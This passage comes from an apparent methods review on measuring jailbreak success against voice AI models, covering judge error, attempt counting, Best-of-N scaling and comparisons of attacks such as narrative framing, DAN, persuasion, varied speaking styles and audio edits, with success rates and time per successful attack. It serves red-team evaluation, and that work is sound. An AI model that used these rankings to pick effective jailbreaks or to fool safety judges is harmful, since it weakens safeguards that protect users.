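If 20 of 1,000 responses are harmful, the true success rate is 2%. A judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would correctly flag 18 of the harmful responses, but it would also flag 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The measured rate would be 67 in 1,000, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the flagged responses would be harmless.

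An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for *a*:

*a* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which is the true rate of 2%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. In this example, precision is 18/67 and the corrected rate is 1.8%. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the two harmful responses the judge missed.

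The full correction depends heavily on the FPR when success is rare. If the evaluator had estimated the FPR at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be 3.1%. At 6% it would be 0.8%, and at 7% it would be negative. A validation sample in which the judge flags 5 of 100 harmless responses is compatible with an FPR anywhere from about 2% to 11%, a range too wide for this correction. Estimating an FPR of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 harmless responses.

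Success rates on voice models are often low enough for false positives to matter. In Roh and colleagues' tests, before any fine-tuning, the HarmBench classifier flagged 40 of Audio Flamingo 3's answers to 520 spoken AdvBench requests (7.69%), but only one of Qwen2.5-Omni's (0.19%). A false positive rate of 5% would have produced about 26 flags, so the classifier rarely mistakes Qwen2.5-Omni's ordinary refusals for harmful answers. This result doesn't show how many of Audio Flamingo 3's 40 flagged answers were harmful, or how the classifier would handle the stranger answers that an attack may produce.

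Judge errors also make attacks look more alike. With the same true positive and false positive rates, attacks with true success rates of 2% and 4% would have measured rates of 6.7% and 8.4%. The second attack succeeds twice as often but would appear to succeed only 25% more often.

At higher success rates, missed harmful responses may matter more than false alarms. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested a combination of three automated judges on 600 human-labelled text responses. The combination wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. With those error rates, it would measure a true success rate of 40% as about 32%.

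### Equally safe systems with different scores

Using the same judge throughout may not make a comparison fair, as Chouldechova and colleagues show. In their example, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other. The judge's TPR and FPR in the table follow from these figures.

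| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

On system A the judge misses harmful responses more often than it flags harmless ones, and on system B it does the reverse. Accuracy hides this difference because it counts both errors equally. Correcting each system's success rate with the judge's TPR and FPR on that system brings both rates back to 50%. Using the averaged error rates for both systems (a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%) gives about 38% and 62%, a wider gap than before the correction.

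Judges behave differently on different models. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn text jailbreaks, used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge. Its agreement with people was 91.3% on GPT-4.1-mini's own responses and 13.4% on DeepSeek-7B's. It flagged none of DeepSeek's harmless responses, so all the disagreement came from harmful responses that it missed. This judge therefore can't be used to rank those two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1, a model from 2023, had an unusual way of responding safely that judges often misclassified as compliance.

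The attack can also change a judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that jailbreaks containing nonsense text may cause incoherent answers, which some judges flag as harmful. Attacks on voice models can also disrupt a model's answers, as when the spoken stories in Yu and colleagues' study led Qwen2.5-Omni to repeat itself or stop early.

The more attempts an attack makes per request, the more likely the judge is to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, up to 18% of requests will produce at least one false success in 20 attempts, even if the model never complies. Feng and colleagues' strongest attack tried 20 voices or languages per request.

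*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on text responses from four models under several attacks, and concluded that the judges performed only slightly better than chance on average. That result applies to difficult cases, because the researchers labelled only responses that a StrongReject scorer had already flagged, which excluded most plain refusals. Judges would do better on a random sample. People found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) harmful, whereas an evaluator who trusted the scorer would have counted all 6,642 as successful attacks. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its counts and its description of the scores support 22%.)

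### Validating a judge for each model and attack

Evaluators should measure a judge's true and false positive rates on responses from the test itself, separately for each model, each attack, and the neutral or unattacked control. A published accuracy figure from another set of responses can help evaluators choose a judge, but not correct its results.

Feng and colleagues come closer to this than most voice studies. They had people label 20 responses for each combination of attack and defence, and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.858, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But this one figure covers all attacks and all ten models. Plain spoken requests without a defence succeeded 7.1% of the time, so a random sample of 20 would include one or two harmful responses, too few to estimate how many harmful responses the judge misses.

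When harmful responses are rare, sampling flagged and unflagged responses separately is more efficient. In the earlier example, people could check all 67 responses the judge flagged, confirming 18 as harmful, and then check a random 200 of the 933 it didn't flag. Those 933 contain only two harmful responses, so the sample would probably include neither. If people found none in the 200, the whole unflagged group could still contain up to about 14, and the evaluator could report a true rate between 1.8% and 3.2%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* skipped the unflagged responses to save money, so readers can't tell from its labels how many harmful responses the StrongReject scorer missed.

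Labellers need written rules for partial, misheard, irrelevant, wrong and interrupted answers. They shouldn't know which attack produced a response or what the judge decided. For a spoken product, they should listen to the answer as well as read it.

Human labels contain errors too. Five raters in Ivry and Watanabe's study identified 97.2% of the unsafe conversations but called 15.3% of the harmless ones unsafe. If 2% of responses were truly unsafe, raters with those error rates would label about 17% as unsafe. Ivry and Watanabe suspect that their procedure encouraged raters to see harm in harmless material, and 100 of the 160 conversations were unsafe. Including plenty of ordinary harmless answers and having at least two people label each response should reduce these errors.

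Rechecking the cases where the labellers disagree with the judge is useful. *AI Security Leaderboard* had people relabel all of these cases without seeing the earlier verdicts. But relabelling only the disagreements can raise the measured agreement and never lower it, because nobody rechecks the cases where the two agree, including those where both are wrong. Relabelling a random sample of the agreements as well would reveal some of those errors.

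The final report should give the number of responses behind each TPR and FPR. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) also breaks its results down by type of response, which shows whether a judge's errors come from the kinds of answer a particular attack tends to produce. If a judge does badly on one model or attack, people can label all of those responses instead, as long as they label the matching control responses the same way.

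## Turning judgements into a success rate

A model can refuse a recording once and comply the next time, so most evaluators try each request several times. After the judge has labelled every response, evaluators can report the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of requests that succeeded at least once. For Qwen2-Audio, the same labels give a success rate of 28% by attempt and 57% by request.

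### Counting attempts or requests

Suppose an evaluator makes *N* attempts at each of *K* harmful requests. Then

per-attempt rate = harmful responses / (*K* × *N*)

any-of-*N* rate = requests with at least one harmful response in *N* attempts / *K*

The per-attempt rate and the any-of-*N* rate are equal when each request gets one attempt. As attempts are added, the per-attempt rate should stay about the same, while the any-of-*N* rate can rise but not fall. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

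The table shows two imaginary models with a per-attempt rate of 2%.

| Attempts per request | Every request has a 2% chance | 2% of requests always succeed, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 2% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 2% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 2% |

A 2% per-attempt success rate can mean that every request has a 2% chance on each attempt, so a persistent attacker eventually gets almost everything, or that the same few requests always succeed and the rest always fail, so repeated attempts gain nothing. In the first case, the any-of-100 rate would be 86.7% if attempts are independent, but that figure alone doesn't show that a single attempt nearly always fails.

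The per-attempt rate is usually better for measuring the effect of a voice or a delay. The any-of-*N* rate estimates how often an attacker would succeed at least once in *N* tries, so *N* should be realistic for the product. Making 100 attempts is much slower and more conspicuous on a phone service that ends the call after a few refusals than through an API.

Every request should get the same number of attempts. Many attacks stop at the first success, which distorts the per-attempt rate. If one request succeeds on the first attempt and another fails 99 times, 1% of all attempts succeed, but the average of the two requests' success rates is 50%. Each attempt should also start a new conversation, since an earlier refusal may affect the next answer.

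### Some requests are harder than others

Yang, Qu and colleagues published both rates for the 350 spoken questions they put to five models in 2024. The middle column below is calculated from the per-attempt rate, assuming that every question has the same chance of success.

| Model | Per-attempt rate | Any-of-five rate if all questions were equal | Measured any-of-five rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.65% | 98.5% | 77.24% |
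| Qwen2-Audio | 28.11% | 80.8% | 56.67% |
| SALMONN-7B | 52.06% | 97.5% | 67.33% |
| SALMONN-13B | 68.76% | 99.7% | 75.33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.44% | 2.2% | 1.81% |

Qwen2-Audio's measured any-of-five rate is 24 percentage points below the equal-chance prediction, so its questions can't all have been equally difficult. When the chance of success differs between questions, many successes are repeats on the same question and don't raise the any-of-five rate. The equal-chance prediction is therefore an upper limit on that rate.

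Dividing the per-attempt rate by the any-of-five rate shows how repeatable the successes were. On SALMONN-13B, questions that succeeded at least once did so on about 91% of attempts, so the model mostly answered a given question harmfully either every time or never. The figure is about 50% on Qwen2-Audio and 24% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Gemini figure is close to the minimum of 20% (one success in five), but it is based on about eight harmful responses per run.

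The choice of rate also changes which model looks worst. SALMONN-13B has the highest per-attempt rate, but Qwen-Audio has the highest any-of-five rate.

Even together, the two rates don't show what would happen with more attempts. Qwen2-Audio's results would fit a model in which each attempt has a 48% chance of succeeding on 59% of questions and no chance on the rest, which would make the any-of-100 rate 59%. They would fit equally well if the chances varied smoothly between questions, following a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1), but the any-of-100 rate would then be about 88%. Publishing the number of successes for each question would help to distinguish these possibilities.

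Those counts also make it possible to match another study's smaller *N*. If a request succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts, its estimated chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *N*) / C(*n*, *N*)

where C(*n*, *N*) is the number of ways to choose *N* attempts from *n*. With two successes in five attempts, three of the ten possible pairs contain no success, so the estimate for two attempts is 70%. Averaging over all requests gives the any-of-two rate. The formula works only when *N* is no larger than *n*.

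### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

Some attacks use a very large *N*. For *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) recorded people reading 159 HarmBench requests aloud, then randomly altered properties such as speed, pitch and background sound before each attempt. They kept trying each request until a judge flagged an answer as harmful or they reached 7,200 attempts. They checked the flagged answers by hand and counted partial help as a success.

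At *N* = 7,200, the success rates were 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% on GPT-4o Realtime and 87% on the open model DiVA. (The paper's introduction gives 72% for GPT-4o Realtime.) The results date from December 2024, and the models are no longer current. These rates are not the chance that a single altered recording would work. An attacker working through the whole set could have needed up to 1.1 million attempts.

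Hughes and colleagues also repeated the unaltered recordings 500 times. At *N* = 500, the altered recordings had three times the success rate of the unaltered ones on GPT-4o Realtime and 4.75 times on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because both sets of recordings had the same number of attempts, this is good evidence that the alterations helped, but it doesn't show that any particular alteration was effective. In separate tests, applying one kind of alteration at a time raised success rates by at most about five percentage points.

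The successful recordings were mostly unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues replayed them, the recordings drew a harmful answer 15% of the time on average, with a median of about 2%. At 2% per attempt, it would take about 34 more attempts to have an even chance of another success. An evaluator who finds a successful recording by searching should replay it before calling it a reliable jailbreak.

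The success rate grew quickly at first and then more slowly. Hughes and colleagues described the growth with a power law,

−ln(any-of-*N* rate) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. The paper tabulates the growth for typed requests, where the attack altered letters instead of sound. On GPT-4o, the rate was 49.4% at *N* = 100 and 74.4% at *N* = 1,000. The negative logarithm fell from 0.706 to 0.296, a factor of about 2.4. Another tenfold increase should therefore reduce it to about 0.124, which corresponds to a rate of 88.3%. The measured rate at *N* = 10,000 was 88.7%.

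For the audio attacks, forecasts of the success rate at 7,200 attempts, based on the first 1,000, were off by an average of 2.5 percentage points. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the comparison covers only a sevenfold increase in attempts on the same requests.

Comparing two attacks at a single value of *N* can also understate how much stronger one is. Adding a spoken jailbreak before each request raised the success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro at *N* = 6,000 from 59.1% to 87.4%, but the combined attack needed only 31 attempts to reach 59.1%. The full curve shows this reduction in attempts, which matters more than the final rate to an attacker who can make only a few.

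### Predicting the effect of more attempts

The power law is surprising because it doesn't hold for individual requests. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used the Best-of-N data to show that the chance of every attempt at a given request failing falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* predicts. The average failure rate over many requests falls more slowly because the easy requests soon succeed and the very hard ones remain.

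They also proved that the average follows a power law only if the set has enough requests with a chance of success close to zero. Specifically, the density of requests with chance *p* must be proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1) near zero, where *b* is the exponent in the power law. Consistent with this, Llama 3 8B was an exception whose success rate rose faster than a power law. Every request succeeded within the permitted attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average. The growth curve therefore depends on the harmful query set as well as the model and attack.

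Very hard requests therefore determine the success rate at large *N*, but a small test can't measure their chances of success well. If a request fails 100 times, its chance of success per attempt could be zero or 0.5%, and at 0.5% it would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts. A simple forecast that uses each request's observed rate would give it no chance of succeeding.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a method called SABER to deal with this problem. It assumes that the requests' chances follow a beta distribution and estimates the shape of that distribution from a limited number of attempts. The forecast is then

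any-of-*N* rate ≈ 1 − (1 − any-of-*n* rate) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

where *n* is the number of attempts made and *α* describes how many requests have chances near zero. A small *α* means many such requests and slow growth. (The paper states the opposite at one point, but its formula gives slower growth for smaller *α*.)

SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple forecast. The tests covered three typed attacks on two text models, so they don't show whether the method works for voice models.

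The same experiments show why comparing attacks at one value of *N* isn't enough to tell which is stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering a prompt's letters worked less often on a single attempt than ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a trained model to add text to the prompt. By 15 attempts, the random alterations had the higher success rate. At 1,000 attempts, they reached 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

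Researchers disagree about how success rates grow with the number of attempts. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a power law for inputs that push the model weakly towards unsafe answers and exponential growth for inputs that push it strongly. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses another theoretical model and predicts no clean power law. A forecast far beyond the number of attempts made depends on which theory is right, so it should never be presented as a measured rate.

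*Escaping Alignment* also separates the number of altered prompts from the number of responses sampled for each. This distinction is useful for speech because an evaluator could make 100 attempts by playing 100 different recordings once each or 20 recordings five times each. The first test covers more voices or distortions, while the second gives each recording more chances to succeed. The evaluator should report both the number of recordings and the number of times each was played.

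### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of success rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. The second is that each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken a failure of coherence to comparing two-year survival on a new medicine with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair however many patients were studied.

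One of their examples is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a text model. An attack that varied the settings for generating text succeeded on 89% of requests, and a rival that added optimised text to the prompt succeeded on 31%. But the first attack was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the rival on only one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time. The two rates therefore don't show which attack was better.

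Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without a jailbreak. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 unaltered prompts from Chu and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks, sampled 50 highly random responses to each, and counted a prompt as a success if any response succeeded. The success rate was 83%, although some of those prompts were harmless. In Chu and colleagues' tests, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model, with about 50 attempts per prompt. Because the two studies used different judges, the five-point gap isn't a reliable measure of what the jailbreak added. But any attack that gets many attempts needs to be compared with repeated sampling alone.

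In a related experiment on Llama 2 13B Chat, the single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, while the any-of-49 rate rose as the answers became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it for others from almost zero to a small chance. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-attempt average, but over 49 attempts the small chances added up. Two evaluations of a voice model should therefore use the same sampling settings, or at least report them.

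A "best of" success rate can mean the share of requests that succeed with at least one delivery, or the rate for the single most successful delivery. Qian and Li's headline 46.3% on Qwen2-Audio counts a request as a success if any of six deliveries works, so it describes an attacker who tries all six. The rate for panic, the most successful delivery, is 40.0%. This estimates what an attacker could achieve by always using a panicked voice, though choosing the delivery after seeing the results tends to exaggerate its strength. Counted per attempt, the same recordings give 29.1% (166 of 570).

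### How uncertain a success rate is

Even a well-designed test covers only some of the requests an attacker might make. Qian and Li's six-delivery attack on GPT-4o succeeded on 15 of 95 requests, or 15.8%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval is a good choice for success rates because it behaves sensibly when successes are rare. For an observed rate *r* on *K* requests, its limits are

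[*r* + *z*²/(2*K*) ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*K* + *z*²/(4*K*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*K*)

with *z* = 1.96. For 15 of 95, this gives about 10% to 24%. An attack that succeeded on 20% of requests in a similar test wouldn't clearly be stronger.

If none of 95 requests succeeds, the interval's upper limit is still 3.9%, so a measured rate of 0% doesn't show that the model is safe. The simpler textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would run from 0% to 0%.

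The Wilson formula treats the observations as independent, but recordings of the same request usually aren't, because a request that succeeds in one voice is more likely to succeed in another. In Qian and Li's study, 25 of the 60 panicked recordings by three people succeeded. Treating them as independent gives an interval of about 30% to 54%. If the three recordings of each request nearly always had the same outcome, the test would contain little more information than 20 recordings, and the interval would be about 23% to 63%. The right width depends on how strongly the outcomes for the same request agree.

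A bootstrap can estimate a 95% interval for the success rate. The evaluator randomly draws new sets of requests and speakers from the original ones, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then keeps every attempt for each selected request and speaker and recalculates the success rate. After several thousand repetitions, the interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. To compare two attacks, each repetition should use the same requests and speakers for both and record the difference between their success rates.

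If each speaker reads a different group of requests, the evaluator should resample speakers together with their requests. Near-duplicate requests should also stay together. With only three speakers, no resampling method can provide much evidence of how the attack would work in other voices, so it is better to report each speaker's result and limit the conclusion to those three.

An interval around a success rate reflects only the variation that the evaluator resamples. Hughes and colleagues resampled attempts while keeping the same 159 requests. Their error bars show how much the success rate might change if those requests were attempted again, but not how much it might change with other requests or speakers.

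Intervals of this kind don't correct for judge error or a poor choice of requests. If either has skewed the success rate, more attempts will narrow the interval without correcting the rate.

### A minimum reporting line

Any published success rate should come with the model and its date, the number of requests and speakers, the number of attempts at each request, the judge, both rates with their intervals, and a control with the same number of attempts. If the attempts include several recordings of a request, it should also come with the number of recordings and how often the evaluator played each one.

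The Qwen2-Audio result from Yang, Qu and colleagues could be reported as follows. The interval is calculated from the published rate, assuming the 350 questions are independent.

In a 2024 test, a locally run copy of Qwen2-Audio was given 350 questions in synthetic speech with a typed instruction, five times each, and Llama Guard 3 judged the responses. Averaged over three runs, 28.11% of attempts succeeded, and 56.67% of questions succeeded at least once in five attempts (95% interval 51% to 62%). In the control, which used the same questions in typed form with nearly the same instruction, these rates were 10.93% and 28.48%.

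## Comparing attack methods on the same models

To rank two attacks, an evaluator has to run both on the same versions of the same models, with the same harmful requests, number of attempts and judge. Both attacks must also have the same access to the models, because an attacker has an advantage if they can send typed text with the audio or read each answer before choosing the next prompt.

Two attacks given the same number of attempts can take different amounts of time and money. Playing a request in another voice is quick, while turning it into a story takes an extra step and makes a longer recording. An evaluator can give both attacks the same number of attempts or the same amount of time, and this choice may change which attack ranks higher. Counting attempts makes sense if the product limits retries; otherwise, time or money is a more suitable measure.

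*JALMBench* and the May 2026 study by Feng and colleagues each ran a range of attacks on one group of models and used one judge to score the responses. Neither gave every attack the same number of attempts.

### Eight attacks on 12 models

*JALMBench* (ICLR 2026) covers ten open models and two commercial ones that are now superseded, GPT-4o's audio model and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The published version uses 246 harmful requests. Without any attack, the models gave harmful answers to 21.5% of spoken requests and 17.0% of typed ones. The strongest attack, AdvWave, succeeded on 96.2%.

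The first version, from May 2025, used only 50 requests, all from AdvBench, but its results for individual models help explain these averages. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (safest) to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success.

Four of the eight attacks are written jailbreaks, which the researchers tested both typed and read aloud. ICA puts three harmful questions and their answers before the request. DAN is a well-known role-play template. DeepInception uses the nested stories described earlier, and PAP uses the persuasion techniques described earlier. The table gives average success rates for the 12 models in the first version.

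| Input | Attempts per request | Typed | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 14.2% | 16.3% |
| ICA | 1 | 16.0% | 10.8% |
| DeepInception | 1 | 42.2% | 21.0% |
| DAN | 1 | 45.3% | 25.0% |
| PAP | 40 | 95.2% | 93.3% |

The first version reports that written jailbreaks succeeded 49.7% of the time when typed and 37.5% when read aloud. Those averages cover four attacks. Three had a single attempt, while PAP had 40 and counted as successful if any of them worked. Without PAP, the averages are 34.5% and 18.9%, so reading the single-attempt jailbreaks aloud cut their average success rate by nearly half. PAP's success rate was close to 100% in both forms, which left little room for a difference.

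Recording length explains part of the loss, since ICA's recordings averaged 330 seconds, which was more than the models could take in. LLaMA-Omni answered 66% of plain spoken requests harmfully, but only 2% of those with ICA's long introduction.

### What changed between the versions

The first version's 49.7% and 37.5% are for written jailbreaks, while the published version's 17.0% and 21.5% are for plain requests, so comparing the two pairs doesn't show that the benchmark reversed its finding about speech. On plain requests, speech already had a slightly higher rate in the first version, 16.3% to 14.2%.

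The request set grew from 50 to 246 requests. Both plain rates are higher on the larger set, while AdvWave's rate hardly changed, from 97.3% to 96.2%. A different mix of topics could explain some of the increase, since the first version reported that models refused openly violent requests more reliably than requests about misinformation or fraud.

Neither version's average shows that speaking a plain request generally makes it more dangerous. In the first version, spoken requests succeeded more often than typed ones on only four of the 12 models, and less often on six. Two models produced the overall increase. The success rate rose from 2% typed to 66% spoken on LLaMA-Omni, and from 12% to 42% on VITA-1.0. The other ten models averaged 15.6% typed and 8.8% spoken.

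### AdvWave and the other audio attacks

The remaining four attacks were designed for voice models. In the first version, they succeeded 72.9% of the time on average, almost twice the 37.5% for written jailbreaks read aloud. They also used very different numbers of attempts, as this table for five of the models shows.

| Model | Plain speech, 1 attempt | Spelled word with typed prompt, 1 attempt | Preset audio edits, 18 attempts | Best-of-N, 600 attempts | AdvWave, 30 rounds |
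|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 6% | 2% | 68% | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 4% | 86% | 22% | 86% | 98% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 66% | 44% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| DiVA | 4% | 34% | 6% | 84% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 36% | 4% | 64% | 100% |

AdvWave's result has little to do with sound. *JALMBench* classes AdvWave as an attack that originates in audio, but used its black-box form, in which GPT-4o changes the wording of the request over 30 rounds. The fairest comparison in the benchmark is therefore with PAP, another wording attack with a similar number of tries. PAP reached 93.3% when read aloud in the first version, four percentage points behind AdvWave. The researchers also tried AdvWave's white-box form and found it less effective.

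GPT-4o both guided AdvWave's rewriting and judged the answers. A search steered by the judge tends to settle on answers the judge scores highly, including some it scores wrongly. The other attacks didn't have this advantage, so a judge not used in the search should have scored all the final answers. With rates this close to 100%, AdvWave would probably still be a strong attack, but its lead over PAP might disappear.

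The spelling attack, introduced by Yang, Qu and colleagues, needed only one attempt. On Qwen2-Audio it did as well as Best-of-N with 600 attempts, and on GPT-4o it beat 18 audio edits by 32 points. Its lead on GPT-4o can't be due to extra attempts, since it made fewer. The attack also needs typed text, and its success rate ranged so widely, from 2% on SpeechGPT to 88% on SALMONN, that an average across models isn't very useful.

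Best-of-N reached a success rate of 84% on DiVA with 600 attempts, close to the 87% that Hughes and colleagues recorded on the same model with 7,200. The two tests used different requests and voices, but the small gap fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that the success rate rises quickly over the first attempts and more slowly after that.

### Voices and architecture

To test the effect of the voice, the first version of *JALMBench* added 700 recordings of the plain requests in three other accents, male and female voices, and nine other languages. Non-US accents tended to raise the success rate. Other languages generally lowered it, which the researchers attribute to the models' poor understanding of those languages.

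*JALMBench* also compares models that encode sound as discrete tokens with models that use continuous features. It suggests that token-based models may inherit more of their safety from text, because spoken and written tokens lie closer together inside the model. If so, models with continuous features would need separate safety training on audio.

Averages calculated from the plain-request results seem to support this. For the three token-based models, the success rate fell from 34.0% with typed requests to 16.0% with spoken ones. For the seven open models with continuous features, it rose from 9.4% to 21.1%. But LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 again account for the whole rise, and the rate for the other five models fell from 10.4% to 8.0%. The researchers attribute the fall on two of the token-based models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, to weak audio performance.

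VITA-1.5 and VITA-1.0 use the same kind of encoding, but VITA-1.0 answered 42% of the plain spoken requests harmfully and VITA-1.5 answered none. Something other than the type of encoding must explain the difference, and safety training is an obvious candidate. The comparison therefore suggests a hypothesis about architecture but provides little evidence for it, since one group has only three models and results vary so much within the other.

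### Six inputs on ten open models

Feng and colleagues used newer models, ranging from 3 to 30 billion parameters, and gave all of them speech without typed text. For each of three wording attacks, a language model rewrote the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench once. The literal version added instructions like those in written jailbreaks, narrative framing turned the request into a role-play, and content dilution surrounded it with harmless tasks.

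The other two attacks followed the Best-of-N approach with 20 recordings per request. The acoustic attack randomly varied the speaker's language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed. The signal attack edited the finished recording, for example by changing its pitch or adding noise. In both, the first recording was the plain request in a neutral voice, and the attack succeeded if at least one of the 20 answers was harmful. An open safety classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, judged all the answers.

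The researchers repeated the test with two defences: the input guard VoiceShield and a defensive prompt that also told the models to answer harmless requests normally.

| Input | Attempts | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt | Seconds per request, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 3.3 |
| Literal jailbreak | 1 | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 10.7 |
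| Narrative framing | 1 | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% | 11.9 |
| Content dilution | 1 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% | 11.2 |
| Speaking styles | 20 | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% | 74.8 |
| Audio edits | 20 | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% | 58.5 |
| Harmless requests refused | 1 | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% | |

Narrative framing is clearly the strongest single-attempt attack when there is no defence. Changing the speaking style also clearly outperforms editing the recording when each gets 20 attempts. There is less support for ranking speaking styles (45.8%) above narrative framing (37.6%), since that compares 20 attempts with one.

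If each recording had an independent 3% chance of success on every request, at least one of 20 recordings would succeed on about 46% of requests. The attack could therefore reach its published rate even if a randomly chosen style were less effective than a neutral voice, which succeeded 7.1% of the time. The study also does not show how many requests would succeed if an attacker tried 20 different stories. Its result means that an attacker who tries 20 styles will succeed on more requests, on average, than one who tells a single story.

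The attack's success may also depend less on sound than the name "acoustic" suggests. Only 283 of the attack's 2,000 recordings are in English, and 100 of those are the neutral ones, so about nine in ten of the varied recordings are translations, with different words as well as a different voice. Translations can help an attacker who needs only one success, even though other languages lowered average success in *JALMBench*.

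Separating these explanations would take 20 varied recordings in English and 20 neutral ones. Text-to-speech software would have to generate each neutral recording separately, because the models always chose the most likely next token and should give the same answer to the same file. Feng and colleagues report the proportions of languages and emotions among the successful recordings, but they warn that these don't measure the effect of any one feature.

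### The ranking on individual models

The order of the attacks also depends on the model. These are the undefended results for five of the ten.

| Model | Plain | Literal | Narrative | Dilution | 20 speaking styles | 20 audio edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 7% | 5% | 5% | 55% | 62% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 2% | 4% | 20% | 16% | 53% | 13% |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 1% | 3% | 9% | 1% | 12% | 6% |
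| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 9% | 45% | 3% | 24% | 1% |
| Voxtral Small | 19% | 74% | 86% | 39% | 66% | 40% |

On Qwen3-Omni and both Voxtral models, one story succeeded more often than 20 speaking styles, even though the story had fewer attempts. The story is therefore the stronger attack on these models, for these requests and this judge. On the other seven models, the speaking styles succeeded more often, but they also had more attempts, so it is unclear which method is stronger.

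Unlike the other models, Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful answers less often under every wording attack than in response to the plain request. The rewritten requests took about 25 seconds to speak, compared with six for the plain ones, so the model may have lost track of them, though the study doesn't test this. An evaluator who tested only Audio Flamingo 3 would have concluded that stories are useless as jailbreaks, even though they were the most effective attack on Voxtral Small.

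### What an attack costs

Feng and colleagues timed each attack from preparing the request to judging the answer. Trying 20 speaking styles took 74.8 seconds per request, more than 22 times as long as the plain request. Generating the speech took 43.5 of those seconds. A story took 11.9 seconds, so an attacker could try about six in the time needed for 20 styles. If even a few of the extra stories worked where the first had failed, the story attack would have the higher success rate in the same amount of time.

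Dividing the time by the success rate gives a rough price for each request on which the attack succeeded.

| Input | Seconds per successful request |
|---|---|
| Narrative framing | 32 |
| Plain request | 47 |
| Literal jailbreak | 61 |
| Content dilution | 68 |
| 20 speaking styles | 163 |
| 20 audio edits | 262 |

By this measure the plain request ranks second-best because it is so quick to send. But it succeeds on only 7.1% of requests, so the measure suits an attacker who would be satisfied if any of several requests succeeded. Someone with a particular request in mind will care more about the success rate.

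The times for the two repeated attacks may be too low. At the speed of the plain requests, the models would need about 47 seconds to answer 20 recordings, but the study reports 24 seconds for the speaking styles and 18 for the audio edits. Stopping at the first success would save some time, but it can't explain so large a difference for the audio edits, which fail on more than three quarters of requests and would need all 20 attempts on those requests.

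The researchers measured these times by sending files to models on their own graphics cards. On a phone line, someone has to play the recordings, which takes about 143 seconds per request for the 20 speaking styles and an average of 25 seconds for a story, plus the time for the answers.

The first version of *JALMBench* reports similar figures for other models and hardware. Attacks could reach a success rate of about 40% within ten seconds, but typically needed at least 100 seconds to exceed 60%.

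### How a defence changes the order

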